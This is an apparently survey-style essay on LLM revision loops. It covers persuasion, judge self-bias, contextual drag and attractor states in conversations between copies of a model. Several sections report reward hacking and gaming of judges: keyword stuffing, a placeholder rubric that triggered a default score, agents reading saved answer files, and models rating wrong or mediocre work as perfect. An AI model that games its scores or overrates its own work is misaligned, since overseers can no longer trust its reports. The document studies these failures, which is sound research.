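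In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) ran a longer loop with a more hostile audience. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote replies to 20 pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen simulated pro-Russian users scored each reply from 0 to 100 and criticised it, and another agent used the criticism to revise the writing instructions. The loop ran for up to 25 rounds, stopping early if eight passed without improvement. For replies to the narratives about NATO, emotional engagement rose and then settled, while the likelihood of sharing rose quickly, levelled off and then dipped slightly. Persuasiveness fluctuated without a steady gain, and across all the narratives it was the hardest of the three to improve.

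Two students then compared pairs of replies. In a first check, their preferences matched the simulated users' only for persuasiveness, and only when the scores were far apart. Many of the refined replies contained grammatical errors, confused metaphors or misplaced emojis. Kronfeld and colleagues added instructions to write naturally and coherently, and in a second check the students picked the refined reply as more persuasive 82% of the time. This comparison can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the added instructions. It also didn't measure whether the replies convinced the students themselves.

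### More persuasive to people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured changes of mind directly. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. In between, most of those in the treatment groups talked with a model that was trying to persuade them. When the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved by 8.3 points on average compared with a control group. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points. Some instructions based on psychological theories of persuasion moved opinions less than the simple request to be persuasive.

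The successful conversations all contained many factual claims, but accuracy suffered. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In another test, a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for open models and made their claims slightly less accurate.

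None of this involved repeated revision, but it suggests that a loop that asked for more persuasion might add more claims, including more false ones. It's unclear whether readers would keep being persuaded further. Hackenburg and colleagues note that theories of communication predict hard limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and that few people may sit through a long, dense political argument outside an experiment.

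Other studies suggest that more effort does not always increase influence. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model on persuasive text increased its effect on people's attitudes, but a further stage of optimisation did not increase it further. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models' influence faded over a ten-question quiz, apparently because participants noticed bad advice and began to discount it. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) comes closest to randomising revision itself. Some participants could request up to three revisions of an app that a model had generated to help them change a habit, and having this option made no detectable difference. People who revised more gave lower ratings, but they may have revised more because the first version suited them badly.

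No controlled study appears to have had a model make a text more persuasive or more extreme over many rounds and measured the effect on readers. Such a study could start with short arguments on both sides of many political issues and have a model revise each under three separate instructions: keep the meaning, make it better, and make it more persuasive. Each chain of revisions would run for 16 rounds, with several chains per argument because two chains can diverge by chance. Each reader would see one version of one argument, taken from round 0, 1, 4 or 16, and rate their position on the issue before and after reading it. Showing the same person several versions would mix the effect of revision with the effect of repetition.

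Holding length constant in some chains would show whether later versions are more persuasive only because they contain more claims. Comparing revised texts with the best of 16 independent drafts would show whether revision achieves anything that extra attempts do not. Fact-checkers would count the false claims in every version, and a model judge would score the same texts.

The main obstacle is the number of readers needed. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that a single 200-word message moves opinions by about 7 points. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, detecting a 2-point difference between two versions with 80% power takes about 1,570 readers per version. Testing three instructions at three rounds, plus the original texts, would take roughly 16,000 people, about a fifth of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

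If text from round 16 changed readers' opinions clearly more than text from round 4, that would support amplification. If both changed opinions equally, the persuasive effect would have settled. If the model judge's scores kept rising while readers' opinions did not change, the loop would only be getting better at persuading the judge.

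## Does the loop's own score track real quality?

Many loops keep a new version only if a judge scores it above the old one. The judge's score is then both the goal of the loop and the evidence that it is working. Write the score as

score = quality + error

where the error is positive when the judge overrates a text. Suppose a model writes two equally good drafts, and the judge gives the more confident one an extra point because it tends to mistake confidence for quality. The loop keeps the confident draft and records a one-point improvement. If the next round makes the draft more confident still, the loop may record another.

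The judge will repeat an error like this however often it reads the text. Other errors come from chance, as when a program happens to do well on the few questions that a loop uses as a test. More questions would reduce these chance errors but would not correct the judge's bias.

### How much models overrated their own work in 2024

Self-bias is the amount by which a model scores its own output above what an outside assessment gives it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured it with two statistics. If a model's error on text i is xᵢ, its own score minus the outside score, the first statistic is the average error over n texts:

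Bias = (1/n)·Σxᵢ

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. A model that overrates two texts by 1 point and underrates a third by 2 points has a bias of zero, although it overrates most of its work. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated the distance skewness:

dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

Both sums run over every i and j, including i = j. The skewness is 0 if the overrating and underrating mirror each other, and 1 if the model misjudges every text by the same amount in the same direction. For the three texts above, the sums are 12 and 16, so the skewness is 0.25.

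The study covered six models and three tasks: translating sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that includes about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. Each model criticised and scored its draft, revised it, and accepted the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. Self-bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks. For most translations, the outside assessment compared the output automatically with a reference translation, but a graduate student also marked errors in a sample from Yoruba. A perfect translation scored 0 and the worst possible score was −25.

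| Model | Bias, first draft | Bias, round 10 | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The human rater, a student, found no measurable improvement in the translations. One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the rater scored this translation at −11. Two revisions later, the translation still described four rats developing diabetes. GPT-4 now scored it as perfect, but the rater still gave it −11.

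The acceptance rule explains part of this growth. A revision replaced the current text only if it scored higher, so the model's recorded score could hardly fall, and bias had to grow unless real quality rose as much. Choosing among independent drafts had a similar effect. LLaMA 2 7B's bias was 8.75 for a single Yoruba translation and 20.9 when it chose the one it scored highest out of 32.

However, an automatic measure rated the later translations as more fluent and easier to understand. A model that scores a translation partly on how well it reads can therefore give a higher score for a real improvement while the meaning stays wrong.

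### One model as writer and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a loop's scores with those of human readers to look for in-context reward hacking. In this kind of reward hacking, scores from an imperfect judge rise without a rise in quality, even though the model's weights don't change.

The experiment started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One model played two roles under separate instructions. As judge, it scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and as author, it rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities graded every version with the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions from the same chain.

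When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to those of human raters. GPT-3.5's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric.

When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays in fresh sessions, without the transcript of the loop, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so it was not simply a bad grader. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the author and the judge both saw one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was wider when both saw three. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

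Their explanation is that a shared transcript leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge may instead raise its score when the transcript shows that the author followed its advice, though this wouldn't explain why unequal histories helped. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have gone undetected.

GPT-4 overrated its essays less. Its scores were higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores also rose towards the end.

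### How newer models judge

These models are long out of date, but an engineer at Anthropic describes a similar problem with much newer versions of Claude. When agents graded work they had just produced, they confidently praised results that a person would find mediocre, especially in subjective tasks such as web design. The engineer therefore had a separate Claude agent grade the designs, using scored examples as a guide.

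These design loops ran for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose before levelling off, and later designs tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The designs also became more complicated to build. These preferences are one person's, and the scores weren't published, but they show why a loop should keep its earlier versions.

A separate judge can also be too lenient. When the engineer later used the same arrangement to build whole applications, early versions of the judge found real faults but rated them unimportant and approved the work. The engineer adjusted the judge's instructions over several rounds before finding its grading reasonable.

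Recent models differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answer and another model's answer of about equal quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the model made similarly consistent choices between two other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answer 23 percentage points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. Two other models decided which answers were equally good, so some of these differences may reflect disagreements about quality.

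When a program can check the answer, a judge's mistakes are easier to identify. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass particular tests. They looked only at tests that the code had failed, and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own code by the rate for unrelated models' code. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The ratio was 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures, so the ratio doesn't mean that GPT-5 passed most of its own. In medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges.

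But a model that misunderstands a programming problem may write the wrong code and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding, as it would if another model had written that code. To separate this effect from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. Judges often voted for the replacement too. Accounting for this removed, on average, about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The models were mostly older than those in Pombal and colleagues' study, so the percentages may not apply to those models.

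A mistaken approval does the same damage to a loop whether it comes from favouritism or misunderstanding. The cause matters when choosing a judge, though, because a second model may not share the first one's favouritism but can easily share its misunderstandings.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them by reading them, without running them. For a randomly chosen program, the model's approval rate was about 47% and the real pass rate was 27%. For the program it rated highest of the 16, approval rose to about 88%, but the real pass rate rose only to 29%. In a related test that added two other models as judges, one of them from a different company, all three accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

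### Luck in a small test

A score can also be too high when the judge has no bias at all. Suppose a loop has ten candidate programs, each of which would pass exactly half of all possible test items, and tries them on 16 items. The average result is 8 out of 16, but some candidates will get easier items for their particular strengths and others harder ones. The standard deviation of a candidate's score is

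√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125

or 12.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 12.5 is about 19. The winner therefore seems to pass about 69% of items, although it is no better than the others. With 256 items the standard deviation is 3.1 points, and the winner's score is only about 5 points too high.

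| Equally good candidates | Excess with 16 items | Excess with 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 30 points | 8 points |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so sixteen times as many items cut it to a quarter. Because it grows with the number of candidates, a longer search can produce a higher score without finding anything better.

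In practice, candidates differ in quality, so the winner's lead reflects both quality and luck. If differences in quality account for a share h of the variance in measured scores, then on average only a share h of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates is real.

Hu and Tang measured how much a loop's own score overstates quality in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), using loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, sorting bank customers' queries, and school mathematics. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items the loop never used. After 20 rounds, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set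 had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

These figures are close to the 19 and 5 in the worked example, but partly by coincidence. The loop chose among only four candidates at a time, and these were similar, which reduces the excess. But it also reused the same items for 20 rounds, which gives luck more chances to build up.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same problem when it started from an instruction that already worked well. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

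| Task | Items in the loop's test | Gain the loop reported | Gain on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Sorting questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Bank queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Bank queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 items, the loop reported more progress than it did with 256 and made less.

Hu and Tang also describe how luck might stop a loop, which they call lock-in. Suppose an instruction that is right 60% of the time gets 12 of the 16 items right, or 75%. A new instruction that is right 70% of the time has to get at least 13 right to replace it. If its luck is independent of the first one's, the chance of that is about one in four. The loop will probably reject the better instruction because it compares the new score with a lucky one that nobody has rechecked.

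The data fit this account without proving it. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round looked 9.1 points better than they were, almost exactly what Hu and Tang's model of the noise predicts. Later changes, which had to beat an instruction the loop had already selected, looked only 5.2 points better than they were, against a prediction of 9.7. This would happen if luck had inflated the current instruction's score, so that a new instruction needed a higher score to be accepted. But drawing new test items every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

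Revision may seem to settle because the loop has locked in a version that got a lucky score. A flat score and a stable text therefore don't show that the model has run out of improvements.

### Scores that rise when something breaks

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops, mostly on legal and commercial documents. In one case, one model, the judge, rated code quality from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without ratings, and the software that read its output recorded each missing rating as a 3. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so rating everything 3 was closer to the reference scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted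 the placeholder instructions as the best version, and a person found the problem only later.

The default rating was a reasonable way to handle an occasional missing answer, and nothing in the loop was designed to favor bad instructions. But the search produced a rewrite that triggered the default every time.

Some of Wahi's other cases involved mistakes in the judge or in the reference answers:

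- A judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent pack them into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, and the agent got no better at finding defects.
- A data error marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions, because following them counted as a mistake.
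- Agents with access to files found saved results that contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of contracts, compared with 68.1% without that access.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its scoring guide, but after four attempts its exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating, with no change to the guide, raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of five out of 54 code collections. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directly, so the improvement is far from certain.

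Even a score free of luck, bias and software faults can lead a loop to make its output worse if the score covers only part of the goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that a loop tests under a time limit. The loop's score counts the inputs a program answers correctly in time, while the true score counts correct answers however long they take. Over k accepted updates, the loop's score can rise from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. For example, a program might begin with 2k correct answers that all exceed the time limit, and each update might bring one of them under the limit but make another incorrect.

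### Do stronger models and outside tests close the gap?

There is a good argument that the problem shrinks as models improve. Let p be the share of answers that are right, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate then exceeds the true one by

gap = w·(1 − p) − r·p

which, as Zhou points out, can never be more than 1 − p. If a model gets 95% of answers right, even a judge that accepts everything overstates its accuracy by only 5 points.

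The older experiments suggest the same. GPT-4's essay scores were closer to the human scores than GPT-3.5's were. In Xu and colleagues' translations, the largest LLaMA 2 model's self-bias levelled off after five rounds, while the two smaller models' self-bias kept growing. The Anthropic engineer found that a separate judge was often unnecessary once Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, because the newer model could do more of the work reliably alone, though the judge still helped with the parts at the edge of the model's ability. Since people tend to give better models harder work, p may not stay high for long.

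Outside information helps too. When a checking program that could see the reference translation told Xu and colleagues' models where their errors were, the translations improved over the rounds and self-bias fell well below its level under self-feedback. (*RefineBench* found the same sort of contrast between unaided and guided revision.)

Quality is harder to verify in scientific papers, because no program can check a whole paper. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, had an agent revise 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of which a conference had rejected, over five rounds. The agent could change the code and run new experiments, and an AI reviewer scored each version without seeing earlier ones. Its scores rose, and so did those of a separate AI reviewer that had no influence on the revisions. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and execution, but only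 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas. This is good evidence that the loop did more than raise its own score, though the second reviewer is also a model and its ratings agree only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.51).

Scores can also rise without new research. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a Qwen model edit 984 papers over ten rounds in response to its own reviews, with no new experiments. The overall score rose for 36% of the papers, although some would probably have scored higher on a second review even without the edits. The study also compared several models' reviews with human ones. Even with the best of five prompts, GPT-5.4's scores differed from the average human score by 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have produced an error of 0.68. Human reviewers also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the disagreement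 comes from the human scores themselves.

An automatic score can be too high and still guide a revision loop well. In *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates interactive lessons, the automatic score averaged 0.54 on 128 pages, compared with 0.25 from people. If the automatic score were too high by the same amount on every page, it would still rank the pages correctly. A score that barely rises with quality is a more serious problem. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by models gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and their scores hardly rose from weaker to stronger papers.

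To show that the gap has closed, a study would have to show that it stops growing as the loop runs. Agreement between the judge and people on ordinary first drafts isn't enough, because the loop moves towards texts that the judge overrates, and these may be rare among first drafts. Repeating Pan and colleagues' design with current models would be a good test. People who had no part in the selection would grade versions from several rounds without knowing which round each came from. The tasks would have to be hard enough that many first drafts fail, since the gap can't be large when nearly everything is right. Some of the loops should also choose among many candidates in each round, because luck and the judge's mistakes can inflate the score more when there is more selection. If the judge's scores and the human scores rose together under those conditions, the loop's own score would be a fair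 measure of its progress.

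## Does the accumulated text push the model further?

A language model chooses each token based on everything in its input. Most writing keeps the style it starts in, so a model trained on it tends to follow a formal letter with more formality and a joke with more jokes. When a revision loop keeps a transcript, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, and a habit in one reply becomes more likely in the next. A fresh session, without that transcript, would not have this effect.

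Copying need not strengthen a habit on average, though. Suppose a model thanks the other speaker in 20% of its replies when there is no transcript, and let s be the share of earlier replies that contain thanks. If the model gives equal weight to its own habit and to the transcript, the chance of thanks in the next reply is

0.5·20% + 0.5·s

A conversation that happens to open with several thank-yous will later contain more of them than one that opens with none. The transcript therefore makes conversations differ more from one another, but the average over many conversations stays at 20%.

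The average does rise if the copying is one-sided. Suppose thanks encourage more thanks but their absence doesn't discourage them, so that the chance is 20% + 0.5·s. The share s then climbs to 40%, where it equals the chance. If the weight on the transcript is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the share climbs to 100%. The same mild habit can therefore stay mild or come to appear every time, depending on how the model responds to what it has already written.

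### A wrong draft in the context

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when their input contains wrong drafts, a loss they call contextual drag. They had 11 models solve problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles with no draft, one wrong draft or two wrong drafts.

To get realistic mistakes, they had the open-weight models attempt each task from scratch and took the drafts from the best three. They kept only problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. They prompted each model to check the drafts before writing its own solution. The table shows percentage accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

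| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |

When given a wrong draft, most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points in mathematics. The strongest models lost much less, and GPT-5 did no worse on one of the other competitions.

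Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models did worse because they failed to notice the mistakes. They stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, but accuracy still fell well short of a fresh start on most tasks. They also separately examined responses in which a model had correctly rejected the draft without being told it was wrong. In those, two Nemotron models recovered and sometimes beat their fresh attempts, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. Selecting responses with good checking should have biased the results in every model's favor, so GPT-OSS-20B's shortfall is stronger evidence that missed mistakes are not the whole explanation.

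In the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, the models copied parts of a wrong draft's structure without repeating the draft itself. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The distance between two attempts is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer to it than their fresh solutions were.

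Cheng and colleagues then ran a revision loop with GPT-OSS-20B, in which each attempt after the first revised the previous answer. Averaged over 16 runs, accuracy gradually fell below that of the first attempt, which is the evidence that revision did harm. When they instead took the most common answer among independent attempts, accuracy rose steadily as they added attempts. A vote usually beats a single attempt, so this comparison mainly shows a better use of the computing time.

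On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B was right 52% of the time from scratch and 19% of the time after seeing one wrong draft from another model. If its own mistakes mislead it about as much, then f, the share of wrong answers that a round fixes in the earlier rule for accuracy, would be about 19%, and starting again would fix a wrong answer almost three times as often as revising it. The loop passed on only the latest answer, so a long transcript isn't needed for this damage. A longer transcript can add to it, since accuracy in a further test dropped more as the number of wrong drafts grew, although correct drafts generally helped.

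### How much text it takes to move a loop

A growing transcript can also make a loop harder to redirect. Kaplanski tested this by inserting a passage into 30-round loops run on GPT-4o-mini and comparing each with a matching undisturbed run. In append mode, where the transcript grows, half of the runs ended in a different group of similar texts from their matches when the passage was about 40 tokens long and written to fit in. But about 35% of pairs ended in different groups even when neither run was disturbed, and lengthening the passage to 400 tokens raised the figure only to about 67%.

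Lasting change took more tokens. When the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, 36% of runs with 400 tokens ended outside their original group, and only about 16% were still in the group they had first jumped to. When the loop kept everything, the share ending outside the original group passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. At 1,500 tokens, about half of the runs also stayed in the group they had jumped to.

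So a longer memory made the loops easier to redirect permanently, because it kept the inserted passage in the input as well as the text that came before it. The shorter memory usually dropped the passage before the end. Keeping both resembles the even-handed copying in the first example more than the one-sided kind.

In replace mode, the inserted passage overwrote the current text, so nearly every run inevitably changed groups. Kaplanski therefore also showed the model the passage for one round without making it the next text, and the share of runs that changed groups fell to 12–32%. The two methods differed by 60 to 80 percentage points in replace mode and by 14 to 34 in append mode. Kaplanski also ran loops as dialogues, but the main estimates of how large a disturbance must be to change a run's group come from append mode.

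Inserting 2,000 tokens at first seemed to produce less stable jumps than inserting 1,500, as only 32% of runs stayed in their new group, compared with 51%. Most of this difference disappeared after the experiment ran for another 50 rounds.

### Two copies of Claude

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy's reply becomes the other's input, and no one else adds text. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4, giving the copies only minimal prompts, such as a statement that they had complete freedom. It described the results in the model's 2025 system card, a report on its testing.

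In 90–100% of the conversations, the models soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

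Even in automated safety tests that assigned Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

Anthropic also let the copies end the conversation. They usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. The near-silence at the end of the longer conversations may therefore be partly due to the copies having no way to leave. In one conversation described in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a collection of such experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye but had to keep replying. They exchanged several empty messages before one copy remarked that the silence was itself a loop.

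### Does each reply raise the tone?

Scott Alexander proposed an explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, which gave it a slight leaning towards talk of consciousness and bliss. On his account, this leaning accumulates in a recursive conversation because each speaker returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If every message were 5% more intense than the last, the tone would be about 19 times as intense after 60 messages.

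But the early messages would look similar if each reply instead closed 5% of the gap to a level the model tends towards. In that case, the tone would eventually level off. Anthropic's word counts can't distinguish between these two patterns because they are totals for whole conversations.

A direct test would give the model single messages of varying intensity and score the intensity of its replies. If the replies were more intense than the messages at every level, Alexander's explanation would predict continued growth. If they were more intense only up to some level, it would predict growth that then stops. None of the self-conversation experiments described here measured this. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions the explanation as a potential mechanism and calls the phenomenon poorly understood.

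Some evidence suggests that building on earlier output isn't enough to produce talk of consciousness, and that the subject matters too. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to focus on their own focus and to continuously feed output back into input. In a control condition, the models wrote a history of the Roman Empire, with an instruction to keep building on what they had already written. Each model then answered a question about its "direct subjective experience", if any. Six of the seven reported an experience in 66–100% of trials after the first instruction and in none after the history task. Each trial used a single continuation, so the study can't show what many rounds would add.

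The seventh model, Claude Opus 4, reported an experience in 82% of trials after the history task and in all 50 trials when the question came with no earlier text. The question was leading, but the result suggests that this model already had more than a slight tendency to report an experience, so a conversation between two copies would not have had to build that tendency from almost nothing.

### Which models reach the spiritual end state

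Other models settle into different patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, for many models, with five open-ended starting prompts per model. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems, with version numbers and acceptance criteria. When the prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, the two copies ended up drafting a line about how gyms grade their routes and then repeated it to each other. When a system prompt banned frameworks, versions and decision trees, the conversation started normally, but a branching decision procedure had appeared by turn 22. The conversation stayed on climbing only when the prompt combined that topic with the ban, and by the end the copies were analysing falls the way an engineer analyses failures.

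The same experiments included versions of OLMo, an open model, saved at different points in its training. At one stage of supervised training, all five conversations locked into two alternating blocks of polite filler. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five became meditative exchanges. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* offers the guess that long conversations push a model back towards its behaviour before chat training. The repetition in the early versions fits this guess, but the meditative style fits less well because it became more common with further training. The OLMo experiments were partly meant to examine this idea, but five starting prompts per version are too few to settle it.

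Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) compared models more systematically in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, running five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Every conversation opened with "Hello!", and the system prompt told each copy that it was talking to another AI agent and could explore anything. A judge model placed the conversation in one of six phases, from opening remarks to "symbolic compression", where the messages shrink to a few words or symbols. The last two phases counted as the spiritual end state.

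| Settled in the spiritual end state | Mostly stayed in earlier phases |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | |

The models in the first column reached the end state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. They come from four companies, and Anthropic has a model in each column, so an explanation based only on Claude's character is too narrow. The models may share training data, though, including published accounts of what Claude did. The division between columns isn't perfect, because 21 of 30 conversations reached the end state in the six models that also took the study's surveys, and at most 20 of those came from models in the first column.

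The models in the second column behaved in different ways. One pair of GPT-4.1 nanos wrote a myth and then discussed how to lay it out as a PDF. A pair of Grok 4.3s followed a lawsuit about a flood. The form of their conversation settled, with message after message opening with the same words, but the plot kept moving on to the next hearing or appeal.

The opening message also affected the result. Under the same system prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the spiritual end state in all five conversations that opened with a greeting and in none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem. The end state therefore depends on both the model and the kind of opening, so the same loop can have several sinks, in the sense used in the earlier section on settling.

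Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted how fast each conversation changed phase. For the models in the first column, the rate fell to about zero in the last two phases, which they interpret as convergence. The scale stops at phase 6, so the rate could be zero there even if the tone kept intensifying. But the example conversations from DeepSeek and Qwen ended in phase 5, one phase below the maximum.

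### Debates and unequal influence

Ko and Geiping looked for end states in more purposeful conversations. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models. They converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly style and approach.

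To show that each model has its own end state, they calculated a basin-separation score from the final replies of the same-model debates. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their centre, and d²(A,B) the average squared distance between a final reply of A and one of B. If B is the model closest to A, the score is

S(A) = d²(A,B) / W(A)

The eight scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 to mean that a model's endings are separate from those of its nearest neighbour. The formula doesn't support that reading. If D is the distance between the two centres, then d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + D², and so

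S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

The score is therefore above 1 whenever the endings vary at all. Two models with the same spread of endings would score 2, and four of the eight scores are below 2.

Other parts of the study make a better case. The debates began in a shared region and the models' average paths moved apart over the turns. Selected debates, repeated with different random seeds, ended in similar places each time, and the models still separated when both speakers had a neutral role. A judge model also found differences in manner. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.33 for remarks about the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. (Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation may be related to its failure to reach the spiritual end state in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiment.)

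When two different models debated, their endings were on average 23.6% closer together than the endings of their same-model debates. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano moved 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved very slightly apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner, on a scale from 0 (where the model ends when debating its own copy) to 1 (where its partner ends when debating its own copy). GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, to 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku moved least, to 0.27.

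Part of that movement would appear even if the partner had no influence. Where a model ends up with its own copy varies by chance, and that variation affects both the movement and the line along which Ko and Geiping measure it, which makes the average movement positive. The changes in manner are easier to interpret. Compared with debates against their own copies, models made more remarks about the conversation when they debated Claude Haiku, and used more flattery when they debated GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. Another model's text in the transcript can evidently shift a model towards the other's habits.

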